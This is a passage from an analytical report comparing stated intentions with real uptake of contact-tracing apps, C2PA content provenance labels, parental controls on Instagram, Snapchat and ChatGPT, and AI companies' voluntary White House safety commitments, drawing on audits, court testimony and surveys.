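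The app described in surveys often differed from the one people were later offered. The British description said that the app would use Bluetooth and location, and that only the NHS would have access to the data. Germany and the UK both started with their own designs. Germany dropped its design after Apple refused to change iPhone settings and hundreds of academics warned about privacy, and the British one failed. Both governments moved to a system from Google and Apple that keeps the codes on users' own phones. The new design addressed the most common objection in the survey, government surveillance, which 42% had mentioned. Uptake still fell far short of stated intentions, so either surveillance had mattered less to people than they said or they did not learn about the change. Altmann and colleagues had found that technical details barely affected people's answers.

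Uptake of the same app can also vary by region. Sun and colleagues compared Canadian provinces that offered the same app and found that 22.8% of people used it in Newfoundland and Labrador but 6.5% in Saskatchewan.

### Testing the bounds

If at least 68% of respondents in each country said yes, then at least 34% of respondents would install the app in Manski's best case. The survey covered adults with phones, who are about 80% of the population, so if no children installed it, the minimum would be about 27% of everyone.

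Italy was still below this minimum after a year, as was Washington State, one of the more successful American states. Germany was below the minimum in August 2020, reached it in November and was well above it by the following summer. France's first app fell short of the minimum, but its second reached it. In England and Wales, downloads were comfortably above the minimum, but the number of active users was only just above it.

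The result therefore depends on the date and on what counts as adoption. The survey question specified neither, asking whether people would install an app "if it became available". German downloads nearly doubled between August 2020 and July 2021, so a planner who needed the protection for the winter of 2020 would have judged the survey differently from one who was willing to wait a year.

The failures do not show that respondents were careless, because the bounds do not cover aggregate shocks such as the receding epidemic, the redesigned app and the missing state programme. The launch-week survey, which came after most of these events, passes easily. Its minimum of 19% is below the 26% of the age group that could have adopted the app, given the number of downloads. But its range is so wide that passing is only weak evidence in its favour.

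### Calmer times

Governments promoted the apps heavily, and 96% of people in the British survey had heard of theirs. Lack of awareness, which normally rules out many potential adopters, was hardly a factor, and between 20% and 38% of Europeans in the four countries downloaded an app within about a year of launch. Few protective technologies get this much promotion, so these figures suggest a lower ceiling on adoption for an ordinary opt-in tool, even if 75% of people say they would install it.

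Other features of the apps may have made people less likely to act on their intentions. The apps mainly protected other people, and 68% of respondents in the five-country survey gave their family and friends as a reason to install one. A warning could keep the user at home for two weeks, while a login tool takes seconds to use. Governments sponsored the apps at a time when many people resented their other measures. People might more often follow through on plans to adopt a tool that protects them, takes little effort and comes from a company they already use. The pandemic figures cannot separate these influences, because all of them were present in every country.

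The lesson about timing is easier to apply to other products. People asked about a hypothetical app in spring overstated their eventual uptake far more than people asked about the actual app in June. A planner who has to survey people before a product exists can ask again once its design, price and sponsor are settled, and rely mostly on the second answer.

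## Content provenance standards

Content provenance is a record of where a photo, video or sound recording came from and how it has changed since. Like a contact-tracing app, it works only if several parties take part, but most of them are companies. A camera maker or AI developer has to create the record, and a social media platform has to keep and show it before a viewer can use it. The stated intentions that matter most here are therefore companies' public promises.

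### How a Content Credential works

The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and its signed records go by the name Content Credentials. Six organisations, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began the work in 2021, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). An AI image generator that supports the standard makes a record in four steps:

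1. It writes a list of statements about the image, such as which program made it and that the program used AI.
2. It calculates a short code from the data in the file. If anyone later changes the image, the code no longer matches.
3. It signs the statements and the code with a private key, much as a PGP user signs an email.
4. It stores the signed bundle, or manifest, in the image file.

An editing program that supports the standard can later add its own signed entry. To check the record, a program called a validator recalculates the code, tests the signature and looks up whether it trusts the signer's certificate, which ties the key to a company or device.

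A valid signature shows which key signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) emphasises that it does not show that the record's statements are true. If a photographer stages a scene, the camera will still sign the photo correctly.

Records are also easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without the manifest, and converting a file to another format can remove the manifest. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) therefore treats an image without a record as having an unresolved origin. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, point out that people could treat a missing record as suspicious only if genuine images carried records too.

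A watermark is a faint pattern that a generator adds to an image or sound while creating it. A detector that knows the pattern calculates how likely it would be to appear by chance. A watermark should survive changes to the file, whereas a signature should fail when someone alters the file. A watermark holds less information than a manifest, but it can point to a fuller record stored elsewhere if the file loses its manifest. Watermarks are weaker in text, especially computer code, because a generator has fewer interchangeable ways to write a line of code than to colour part of an image.

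### Membership and pledges

"Adoption" of provenance standards can mean that a company joins the coalition, that a camera or generator attaches records by default, that a platform keeps those records, that the platform shows them, or that a viewer notices and understands them. Companies have publicised joining the coalition more than the other steps, but it is the weakest evidence of use.

The coalition lists hundreds of members, including camera makers such as Sony and Nikon. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI sit on its steering committee. TikTok is an ordinary member, and Twitter was one until Elon Musk bought it and renamed it X.

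In 2023, Google, OpenAI and other AI developers promised the White House that they would develop systems to "ensure that users know when content is AI generated". In February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 technology companies signed an accord against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. Neither pledge specified what share of content would be marked, so using either as a forecast requires guessing that share.

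Some platforms made more specific promises. In 2024, TikTok and LinkedIn said they would use Content Credentials to label AI-generated video, and Meta said it would use them for images. In April 2025, Pinterest made the same promise about images. The platforms did not specify in these promises how much of the AI content they hosted would end up with a label.

### Which files carry a mark

Researchers and journalists have audited how far AI developers mark their output. In the most recent audit, *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) made 17 realistic images and videos with ten popular AI tools in September 2026. Fifteen of the files carried a machine-readable signal, and six of the ten tools attached a Content Credential that a public validator could check. Some files also carried a watermark, including Google's SynthID in files from OpenAI and Runway.

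Practice comes closest to the promises at this step, but the ten tools are all well known. Someone who wants to deceive people can choose a tool that adds no mark, or remove the mark before posting. The 15 of 17 figure also covers only files in a test, and nobody knows what share of all AI-generated media starts out with a mark.

AI companies sometimes mark content in only some versions of a product. In October 2025 OpenAI attached Content Credentials to videos from its Sora app but not to videos from the version it sold to software developers. Sora videos also carried a visible logo, as did those from Google's Veo, according to The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025). Other companies soon offered tools to remove Sora's logo.

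Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, an audit from March 2026, found that Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to images from its own generator, although it helps run the coalition behind them. Meta instead used a metadata tag from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for news media. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* reports that Instagram recognised some of these images as AI-generated but that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. A mark is therefore of little use if the receiving platform looks for a different one.

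The evidence for cameras is thinner. Some models, including Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone and Nikon's Z6 III, can sign photos, but the number of such models is a poor measure of the share of photos that carry a record.

### What platforms kept and showed

In October 2025 The Washington Post made a video with Sora, confirmed that it carried a Content Credential and posted it on eight social media platforms. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, and they had to click on the video's description to see it. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

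One video is a small test, but a larger test that month had similar results. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and 169 of them (33%) were correctly labelled. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool, while Google and Meta often failed to label content made with theirs. The companies that responded did not dispute the findings and said that labelling was still a work in progress.

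Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read Content Credentials but sometimes use them only internally. A platform can therefore truthfully say it has adopted the standard even if viewers never see the credentials.

Indicator repeated its test in March 2026 with more than 200 items from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded their 17 files in September and checked for labels after 24 hours. Some platforms did not accept every file, so the researchers made 59 uploads in all.

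| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Share labelled, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

A company's role in the coalition did not predict its results. Google, Meta and Microsoft all sit on the steering committee, yet in March the results for the platforms they own ranged from 14% (Instagram) to 67% (LinkedIn).

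Instagram's jump from 14% to 82% seems too large to be explained by the researchers' choice of tools. Five of the September files came from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, the same companies whose tools Indicator had used, and Instagram labelled all five. At the March rate, the chance of that would be less than 1 in 10,000. Instagram probably changed how it detects AI content, although the upload device also affected Indicator's results and may explain part of the difference. A forecast based on the March figure would have been wrong within six months, which shows how quickly a platform can raise adoption when the decision is its own.

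Progress was not always steady. In March YouTube labelled every OpenAI item in Indicator's test, but in September it did not label the one OpenAI video that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded. TikTok did not label either OpenAI file, although both carried a Content Credential and two other machine-readable signals. All seven uploads of files from Google's Gemini received a label.

Platforms still removed most of the original signals from the posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues made and then downloaded, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could detect. Only TikTok consistently attached a new signal when it labelled something. Someone who reposts a labelled video downloaded from another platform will therefore usually share a file without a manifest.

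### Deepfakes already in circulation

Uploading a freshly made file is an easy test, because nobody has tried to hide its origin. To see what happens to ordinary posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 recent posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and examined 500 by hand, 400 of them from searches for sensitive topics such as war, floods and Donald Trump. Among these they identified 43 deepfakes, defined as generated or manipulated images and videos that a viewer could take for genuine. Fourteen of the 43 (33%) had a platform label. Across the whole sample, deepfakes with visible view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

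The platforms labelled 61% of test uploads but only 33% of the deepfakes that researchers found on sensitive topics. People who post misleading videos have more reason to remove the marks, and many of the videos have probably passed through several platforms and editing programs. The true rate could be lower than 33%, because the researchers counted only deepfakes they could recognise and may have missed the most convincing ones, which may also have been unlabelled. The figure is also imprecise because the sample included only 43 deepfakes.

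Much of the labelling also depends on the people who post. On Instagram and TikTok, where the source of a label was visible, creators added about 40% of the labels themselves. Instagram asks creators to label realistic video and audio but not images, and X has no such rule. Platforms that rely on automatic detection risk labelling genuine work as AI-generated. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms that let people appeal against a mistaken label, Pinterest and Vimeo.

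### Do viewers use the labels?

Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research in which social media users generally valued labels on AI-generated content and would have preferred all such content to be labelled. Like the email users who wanted protection from impersonation, they were endorsing something that would require nothing of them. Their answers do not show whether they would look for a label or change their minds because of it.

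Viewers first have to be able to see the label. All the labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on TikTok and X were directly visible, compared with 82% on YouTube and 60% on Instagram. The rest were in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open. Few people are likely to open it for a video they have no reason to doubt.

Research on people who do see a label gives mixed results. Arosha Bandara and Dilrukshi Gamage found that labels effectively informed people that content was fake. Other studies cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues found that viewers were confused about what the labels meant, or that deepfakes still influenced people who had been warned about them. Some found that a label made people less likely to believe a true claim illustrated with an AI-generated image.

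Labels can also make unlabelled fakes more believable, because viewers may assume that anything without a label is real. In the audit, 43 of the 400 posts on sensitive topics (10.8%) were deepfakes, and 14 of those were labelled. Of the 386 unlabelled posts, 29 (7.5%) were deepfakes, so a missing label lowered the chance that a post was fake by only about three percentage points.

Creators may also have a reason to avoid labels, since some studies found that people engage less with labelled posts. A creator who earns money from views could sincerely support labelling in a survey and still leave their own posts unlabelled.

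### Multiplying the steps

Each step depends on the one before, so the share of items that reach a viewer with a usable record is the product of the rates at each step. Suppose generators sign 50% of AI-generated items, platforms preserve the record on 40% of those and display 50% of the preserved records, and viewers notice 30% of the displayed records. The share is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3%. The table uses these invented rates to show what different improvements would achieve.

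| Change | Signed | Preserved | Displayed | Noticed | Items with a record that a viewer notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% | 50% | 30% | 3% |
| Generators sign everything | 100% | 40% | 50% | 30% | 6% |
| Platforms keep and show every record | 50% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 15% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 30% |

At these rates, a rule that covers only generators can at most double the result, while one that covers only platforms can multiply it by five. Even if every generator and platform complied, viewers would not notice the record on 70% of items.

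Small errors in the rates also compound. A forecaster who overestimates each of the four original rates by ten percentage points would predict 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 7.2%, more than twice the true figure of 3%. If someone downloads an item from one platform and reposts it on another that also preserves 40% of records, the true figure falls from 3% to 1.2%.

The calculation wrongly assumes that the steps are independent. People who post fake war footage have more reason to remove a provenance record than people who post harmless AI art. The average share could therefore be 3% even if the share is close to zero for the items that worry governments most.

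Counting surviving records also leaves out content that has a label but no record. A platform can read the record, add its own label and then discard the record, as most did in the September test. The viewer learns that the video is AI-generated but cannot check who signed it. Planners should count labels if they only want people to know that AI made something, and surviving records if they want journalists to be able to trace an image. The count of surviving records will be lower.

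### Can people rely on the signatures?

In April 2026 a team from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the firm Hacker Factor and the US National Security Agency argued that the standard does not achieve its own security goals. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, examined versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the C2PA specifications, along with cameras and validators that use them. The specifications promise that validators can detect tampering with the record and with the protected parts of the file. The researchers found several ways around this:

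- They replaced the date attached to a signed image, and validators displayed the new date without a warning.
- They changed the location in a photo from a Pixel 10 Pro, which stored it in a part of the file that the signature did not protect. A validator displayed the false location.
- A photographer showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid, while another reported it as invalid.
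- An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

The coalition also certifies products that conform to its standard, but Golaszewski and colleagues say it bases certification largely on companies' own reports and does not examine their code. They recommend against relying on the standard yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

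Some of these weaknesses follow from deliberate choices about privacy. The specifications make it optional to check whether a certificate has been revoked, because the check could reveal which files someone is looking at. They leave parts of a file unprotected so that a photographer can delete a photo's location without invalidating the signature. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that additional signatures and lists of revoked certificates would protect privacy better. The coalition adopted some of their suggestions in version 2.3 in January 2026, and Google adopted some in the Pixel 10 Pro. Version 2.4, released in April, resolved none of their remaining concerns.

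These flaws matter most when someone uses a record to prove that a photo is genuine. They matter less for labelling AI content, because someone passing off a fake can usually delete the record instead of forging one. Still, a widely reported forgery with a valid signature could damage trust in all Content Credentials. A forecast based on today's promises would not account for this.

Watermarks offer a partial check on signed provenance records. If a signed record lists a camera as a photo's source but the image contains an AI watermark, a reviewer has reason to investigate. Ordinary viewers will benefit only if a platform checks both and tells them about the conflict.

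### What the law required in late 2026

By the end of 2026, some of these voluntary promises had become legal duties. The EU, California and China all regulate labelling, but they place the duties on different companies.

| Jurisdiction | Generators | Social media platforms |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Must mark output from 2 August 2026, or from 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale before August | No specific duty to label, but large platforms must reduce systemic risks, and labelling is one listed way to do so |
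| California | Must embed hidden marks from 2 August 2026 | Large platforms must detect and show provenance data from 1 January 2027 |
| China | Must add visible and hidden marks from 1 September 2025 | Must check for marks and label AI content from 1 September 2025 |

The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a form that computers can detect, and companies that publish deepfakes to disclose them (European Commission, 2026, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*). Providers that fail to mark their output face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). People who post deepfakes in a purely personal capacity are exempt from disclosing them, which could cover a large share of social media users.

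A voluntary code of practice gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. The European Commission (2026) reports that about 190 organisations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed it by the end of July 2026. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes a layered approach to marking content that includes signed metadata. Signatures on this code are better evidence of future behaviour than the White House pledges were, because companies that do not sign must still comply and prove that their own methods are adequate. But the code covers companies that generate and publish AI content, so Google and Meta, which signed as AI providers, made no promise under it about how YouTube and Instagram would treat files that other people upload.

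A separate law, the Digital Services Act, covers platforms. It lists prominent deepfake labels as one way for very large platforms to reduce risks, but does not require them. The EU's legal duty is therefore firmest at the step where practice was already closest to the promises, rather than at the step where platforms lose most of the provenance records.

California regulates AI generators, websites that host AI models, and recording devices. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that the state's AI Transparency Act first applied to generators with more than a million monthly users, with penalties of $5,000 per violation per day. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that an amendment removed this threshold on 30 September, so the act now covers any generator that people in California can use. From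 2027, websites that host AI models may not knowingly offer models that don't add hidden marks. From 2028, makers of cameras and other recording devices must let users include provenance data in what they capture.

China's rules have bound both generators and platforms the longest. Platforms there must check uploaded files for a hidden mark and add a visible label if they find one. They must also label content that the user declares to be AI-generated, and unmarked content that they suspect is AI-generated.

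A legal duty does not guarantee immediate adoption. California's law, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires generators above the user threshold to offer the public a free tool for detecting their own content. On 12 August, Indicator reported that it had found such tools for six of 13 companies and had fooled all but one of the tools. The law had been in force for only ten days, but companies had known about the requirement since 2024.

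The September audit came seven weeks after the EU's rules began to apply, when generators already on sale still had until December to comply. Fifteen of 17 files already carried a signal, so the best-known tools probably had little left to improve by the deadline. California's duty on platforms could make a bigger difference. Researchers could measure its effect by repeating the same uploads early in 2027, ideally also from countries without such a duty.

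## Parental controls on social media and AI chatbots

Parental controls let an adult limit or monitor what a child does in an app. On the largest social networks and on ChatGPT, the parent and the teenager usually have to link their accounts first, and the teenager can refuse. Adoption therefore depends on both of them, so a survey that asks parents whether they want such controls leaves out the teenager's decision.

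### How a parent and a teenager link accounts

Instagram calls a linked account "supervision". A parent sends an invitation through Meta's Family Center website, and the teenager has to accept it. The parent can then limit daily use and see whom the teenager is messaging. Meta's *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen’s Algorithm and More* (2026) announced that one invitation would also cover Facebook, Messenger and Meta Horizon. Snapchat's Family Center also requires both people to opt in, according to Michigan Public (2022).

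ChatGPT's parental controls work in much the same way. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains that a parent sends an invitation and can manage the teenager's settings once the teenager accepts. A teenager can also invite a parent. According to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*, linked parents can set quiet hours and control features such as voice mode and image generation, but they cannot read the chats. Neowin's *OpenAI launches parental controls for ChatGPT to protect teens* reports that ChatGPT notifies the parent if the teenager unlinks the accounts.

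In 2021, a TikTok employee explained that teenagers could unpair their accounts from a parent's through a "hidden" option, and a colleague replied that this "renders the feature kinda useless" (Norring, 2026). Bridgette Norring, whose son died after buying a counterfeit pill from a dealer on Snapchat, included the exchange in a collection of internal documents she gave the US Senate, which had come out in lawsuits against technology companies.

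As with 2FA, some people drop out at each step, but here both a parent and a teenager have to follow through. Suppose that 60% of parents in a survey say they would supervise their child's account, half of those parents send an invitation, and 40% of the teenagers who receive one accept. Linked accounts would then cover 12% of teenagers (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4), a fifth of the share in the survey. The teenagers who accept may also be the ones whose parents already know what they do online, so many of those at greatest risk could be left without linked accounts.

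### What parents say and what companies have counted

Meta has commissioned surveys of American parents, with very favourable results. In a survey by the polling firm Ipsos (2025), 41% of parents of 13- to 17-year-olds said that planned content settings would make it much easier to understand what their teenagers might see on Instagram, and nearly half said the settings would make it somewhat easier. Meta's *Understanding the Lawsuits Regarding Social Media and Teen Mental Health* cites another finding, that 94% of parents called Teen Accounts, Instagram's automatic restrictions for teenagers, helpful for parents.

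Both questions measure approval of something Meta does by itself. Parents can approve without ever opening Family Center, so neither result can predict how many will send an invitation.

In written answers to senators after a January 2024 US Senate hearing, Snap's chief executive said that about 200,000 parents used Family Center, Snapchat's parental controls, and about 400,000 teenagers had linked their accounts (Spiegel, 2024, *Questions for the Record for Mr. Evan Spiegel*). Snapchat had about 60 million daily users aged 13 to 17 worldwide in 2023, so about 0.7% of them had a linked parent some 18 months after Family Center launched. In the US, Snapchat had more than 20 million teenage users (Spiegel, 2024, *Testimony of Evan Spiegel*). Even if every linked teenager were American, the US share would be only about 2%, or slightly more if the 20 million include 18- and 19-year-olds.

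The ratio of two linked teenagers per parent is odd, since many parents have only one teenager on Snapchat. Perhaps the 400,000 includes everyone who ever linked an account, while the 200,000 covers only parents who still use the tool. If so, fewer than 0.7% of teenagers were supervised.

Snap may not have wanted wide adoption. According to an internal document quoted by Norring, the main purpose of Family Center was to have something to show regulators, the press and interested parents, "rather than broadly tell everyone to adopt this". Norring chose the extracts to make a case against the companies. But if this extract reflects Snap's policy, the 0.7% uptake is for a tool that Snap hardly promoted, and a heavily promoted tool might have higher uptake.

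Meta has been less specific. In May 2026 it announced that the number of US teenagers under supervision on Instagram had more than doubled in a year, but it gave neither number. The share of teenagers supervised could have risen from 1% to 3%, or from 15% to 35%. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, could not recall in court in August 2026 whether Meta had ever disclosed the share of teen accounts with parental controls turned on, according to eNCA's *Instagram chief admits touting teen safety tool* (2026).

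### Reminders that few teenagers set

Mosseri was testifying in a trial in which 29 US states accused Meta of designing its products to hook children. The evidence included figures for two tools that teenagers could turn on without a parent. Take a Break, launched in 2021, reminds people to stop scrolling, and Quiet Mode, launched in 2023, silences notifications at night.

The day before Mosseri testified to Congress in December 2021, Meta published a post under his name announcing that more than 90% of teenagers who set Take a Break reminders kept them on. According to internal documents, adoption of the feature was only 1.8%. Mosseri admitted in court that Meta had not disclosed the low adoption.

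Adoption of Instagram's Quiet Mode reached 8.7%. George Volichenko, a former Instagram data scientist, testified that the setting was hard to find and that Meta's leadership had not approved turning it on by default for younger teenagers. He said that turning such features on by default would have noticeably reduced the time people spent on the app. Instagram's director of product design conceded that the company "knew adoption rates would be lower" if the setting was not on by default.

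Mosseri replied that low participation is normal, since only one person in 50 posts a photo or video on Instagram on a given day, according to Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*. The comparison is weak because different people post on different days, so far more than 2% post over a year, whereas someone has to set a reminder only once. His better answer was that time limits are now on by default for teenagers.

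### Teen Accounts

Meta launched Teen Accounts in 2024 and places teenagers in them automatically. The accounts are private and limit what teenagers see and who can contact them. Under-16s need a parent's permission to loosen any of these settings. Meta reports that 97% of 13- to 15-year-olds in the US have kept the restrictions. In October 2025 it added a content setting modelled on film ratings for ages 13 and over. Meta's *New 13+ Content Settings for Teen Accounts Expanding Globally* (2026) reports that nine in ten teenagers have stayed in that setting.

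| Protection | Who has to act | Published figure | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat's Family Center, early 2024 | Parent and teenager | About 0.7% linked | Daily users aged 13 to 17 worldwide |
| Instagram supervision, May 2026 | Parent and teenager | "More than doubled" in a year | None given |
| Take a Break | Teenager | 1.8% | Teenagers on Instagram |
| Instagram's 13+ content setting | Nobody | About 90% stayed | Teenagers whom Meta placed in it |
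| Teen Accounts, ages 13 to 15 | Nobody | 97% stayed | US teenagers whom Meta placed in them |

The last two figures are Meta's own, and they are weak evidence of what teenagers want. According to Meta's Family Center site, a parent can give permission to loosen the content setting only if the family has set up supervision. For teenagers without supervision, the setting is therefore closer to a mandate than a default. If 5% of teenagers had a supervising parent, 95% would stay in the setting even if every supervised teenager asked to loosen it and every parent agreed.

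Sixteen- and 17-year-olds would provide a better test because they can loosen most of the other restrictions without a parent, but the 97% figure does not include them. Snapchat would also be a good test, since all its teenage users can change their default settings without a parent's consent, but Spiegel told the senators that Snap had no data on how many did so in 2023.

The denominator also leaves out teenagers who signed up with an adult's date of birth, unless Meta detects them. If half of young teenagers did so and Meta detected none of them, 97% of the accounts it knew about would be about 49% of all young teenagers. In a 2023 chat in Norring's collection, TikTok employees discussed a figure of 85% for the share of "teen" users whom the app treated as 18 or over. They blamed children for lying about their age, but no one in the chat explained how the figure was calculated.

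Teenagers can also stay in a restricted account without being well protected. In September 2025 the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy, the former Meta engineering director Arturo Béjar and several parents' organisations tested 47 of Instagram's 53 safety tools for teenagers. About 64% were no longer available, did not work or were very easy to bypass, according to WORLD's *Instagram unsafe for teens by design, report says*. In a smaller test reported by the Star Tribune, four of five people who tried Teen Accounts had distressing experiences with content Instagram recommended.

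Meta hired Alice, an online safety company, to test the newer content settings. Alice found that accounts in the default setting saw 68% less mature content than accounts on a competitor's teen service, and that teenagers could not choose the loosest setting without a parent's permission. Alice tested content settings, while the 2025 group tested a wide range of tools. Alice's test is also more recent, so Meta may have improved some of what the earlier testers criticised. The 68% figure is relative to a competitor, so it does not show how much mature content remained.

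The trial ended in a settlement, which a judge approved on 26 August 2026, giving Meta six months to make the product changes, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists a two-hour daily limit across Instagram and Facebook, which teenagers can turn off only with a parent's permission, and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. Neither applies to direct messages. Meta urged TikTok and YouTube to do the same, arguing that teenagers who meet restrictions on one app move to another. Figures for one app therefore do not measure how much total exposure has fallen.

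The new limits may also raise the number of supervised accounts because teenagers want more access, largely regardless of how worried their parents are. If teenagers need a linked parent to get more than two hours, as they already do to loosen the content setting, many will ask a parent to link. Such requests may explain some of the doubling that Meta reported.

### ChatGPT and other chatbots

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT on 29 September 2025. As of late 2026, neither OpenAI nor any other chatbot maker appears to have published how many teenagers have a linked parent, or a comparable figure. Comparing uptake with parents' stated intentions would require the share of active under-18 accounts with a linked parent, for one country and one month. Counting how many of those links remain after 90 days would show how many families give up.

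Other companies have added chatbot controls to their existing supervision tools. Meta says parents who supervise a Teen Account can see the topics their child has asked Meta AI about in the past seven days. Snapchat lets parents restrict its My AI chatbot through Family Center (Fox 13 Seattle, *Snapchat allows parents to limit their teens from using app’s ‘My AI’*, January 2024). Only linked families can use these controls, so in January 2024 the My AI restriction could have reached at most about 0.7% of Snapchat's teenage users.

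Age estimation lets a company turn on protections without a parent or teenager doing anything. Meta uses AI to find users it suspects are teenagers and moves them into Teen Accounts, even if they gave an adult birth date. When OpenAI launched its parental controls, it described them as a step towards a system that would predict whether a user is under 18 and apply teenage settings automatically, according to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT launches parental controls*.

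The share of teenagers protected then depends mainly on the system's accuracy. Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 users are under 18, and that the system identifies 80 of them but also flags 5% of the 900 adults. It would protect 80% of the teenagers, far more than any known figure for linked accounts. But 45 of the 125 people it flagged would be adults, who might have to prove their age to get the full service. If the company adjusted the system to flag fewer adults, it would miss more teenagers. Surveys of parents' intentions would not help estimate any of these numbers.

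Protections that companies turn on do not always work. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, promising stronger built-in safety protections and notifications to parents about dangerous chats. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay as advertised, but that no parent received an alert when testers on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old and talked for 15 minutes about hurting herself. Other conversations lasted up to an hour.

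Testers sent ChatGPT 450 prompts on teen safety and received two parent alerts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). That ratio exaggerates the failure if many prompts belonged to the same conversation, because one alert per conversation could be enough. The hour-long conversations that triggered no alert are stronger evidence of failure. OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts.

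### Why few parents may link accounts

Low uptake can have several causes, and the forecast depends on which ones apply. Some parents may not know that the tools exist. If Snap chose not to promote Family Center widely, as the internal document suggests, better publicity could raise uptake. Snap told the Senate that it had surveyed parents and teenagers about their awareness of Family Center, but its answer did not include the results.

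Other parents may know about the tool but not use it, because they trust their child or prefer to talk about what happens online. More publicity would hardly change their behaviour, and counting their children as unprotected would overstate the problem. Parents of a 17-year-old are more likely to feel this way than parents of a 13-year-old, so forecasters should treat the ages separately.

Some parents may also doubt that the controls work, and the tests of Instagram and ChatGPT justify that doubt. Parents who link accounts and rely on alerts that never arrive could be worse off than parents who never linked, because they may watch their children less closely. The Youth AI Safety Institute worries about this false confidence. Better controls would persuade some doubtful parents to use them, but probably only after independent tests showed the improvement.

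Companies already hold data that would help separate these explanations. If parents send many invitations and teenagers accept few, the teenagers are the obstacle. If parents send few invitations even after a prominent prompt in the app, lack of awareness is probably not the main reason. A short survey of parents who saw the prompt and ignored it could then show whether they trusted their child or doubted the tool.

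## Safety promises by AI companies and adoption plans by businesses

In many of the earlier cases, companies decided the outcome by setting a default or withdrawing a feature. They also state their own intentions. AI developers promise to make their systems safer, and other businesses report in government surveys whether they plan to use AI.

An organisation's intention differs from a person's in several ways. It is often public, so outsiders can compare it with what the organisation does. This gives managers a reason to keep a promise, but also to word it loosely. The people who made the promise may leave or lose control, as at Twitter, which belonged to the C2PA until Elon Musk bought the company. Competition can make a promise expensive to keep, because a developer that delays a model for safety bears the cost while its rivals carry on. Laws can turn a promise into a duty, as they did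 in the EU and California for marking AI-generated content. Pledges also have few signatories. If one of 20 companies changes its mind, the share that complies falls by five percentage points, whereas in a survey of thousands of people, individual errors may cancel out.

### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to mark AI-generated content, to have testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to share information about risks, and to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy to run the model.

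Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. To earn the point for empowering its trust and safety team, for example, it had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or authority. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

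The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), and Apple lowest, with 4 (13%). The table shows how much the results varied between promises.

| Promise | Companies with published evidence (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report uses for which their models are unsuitable | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
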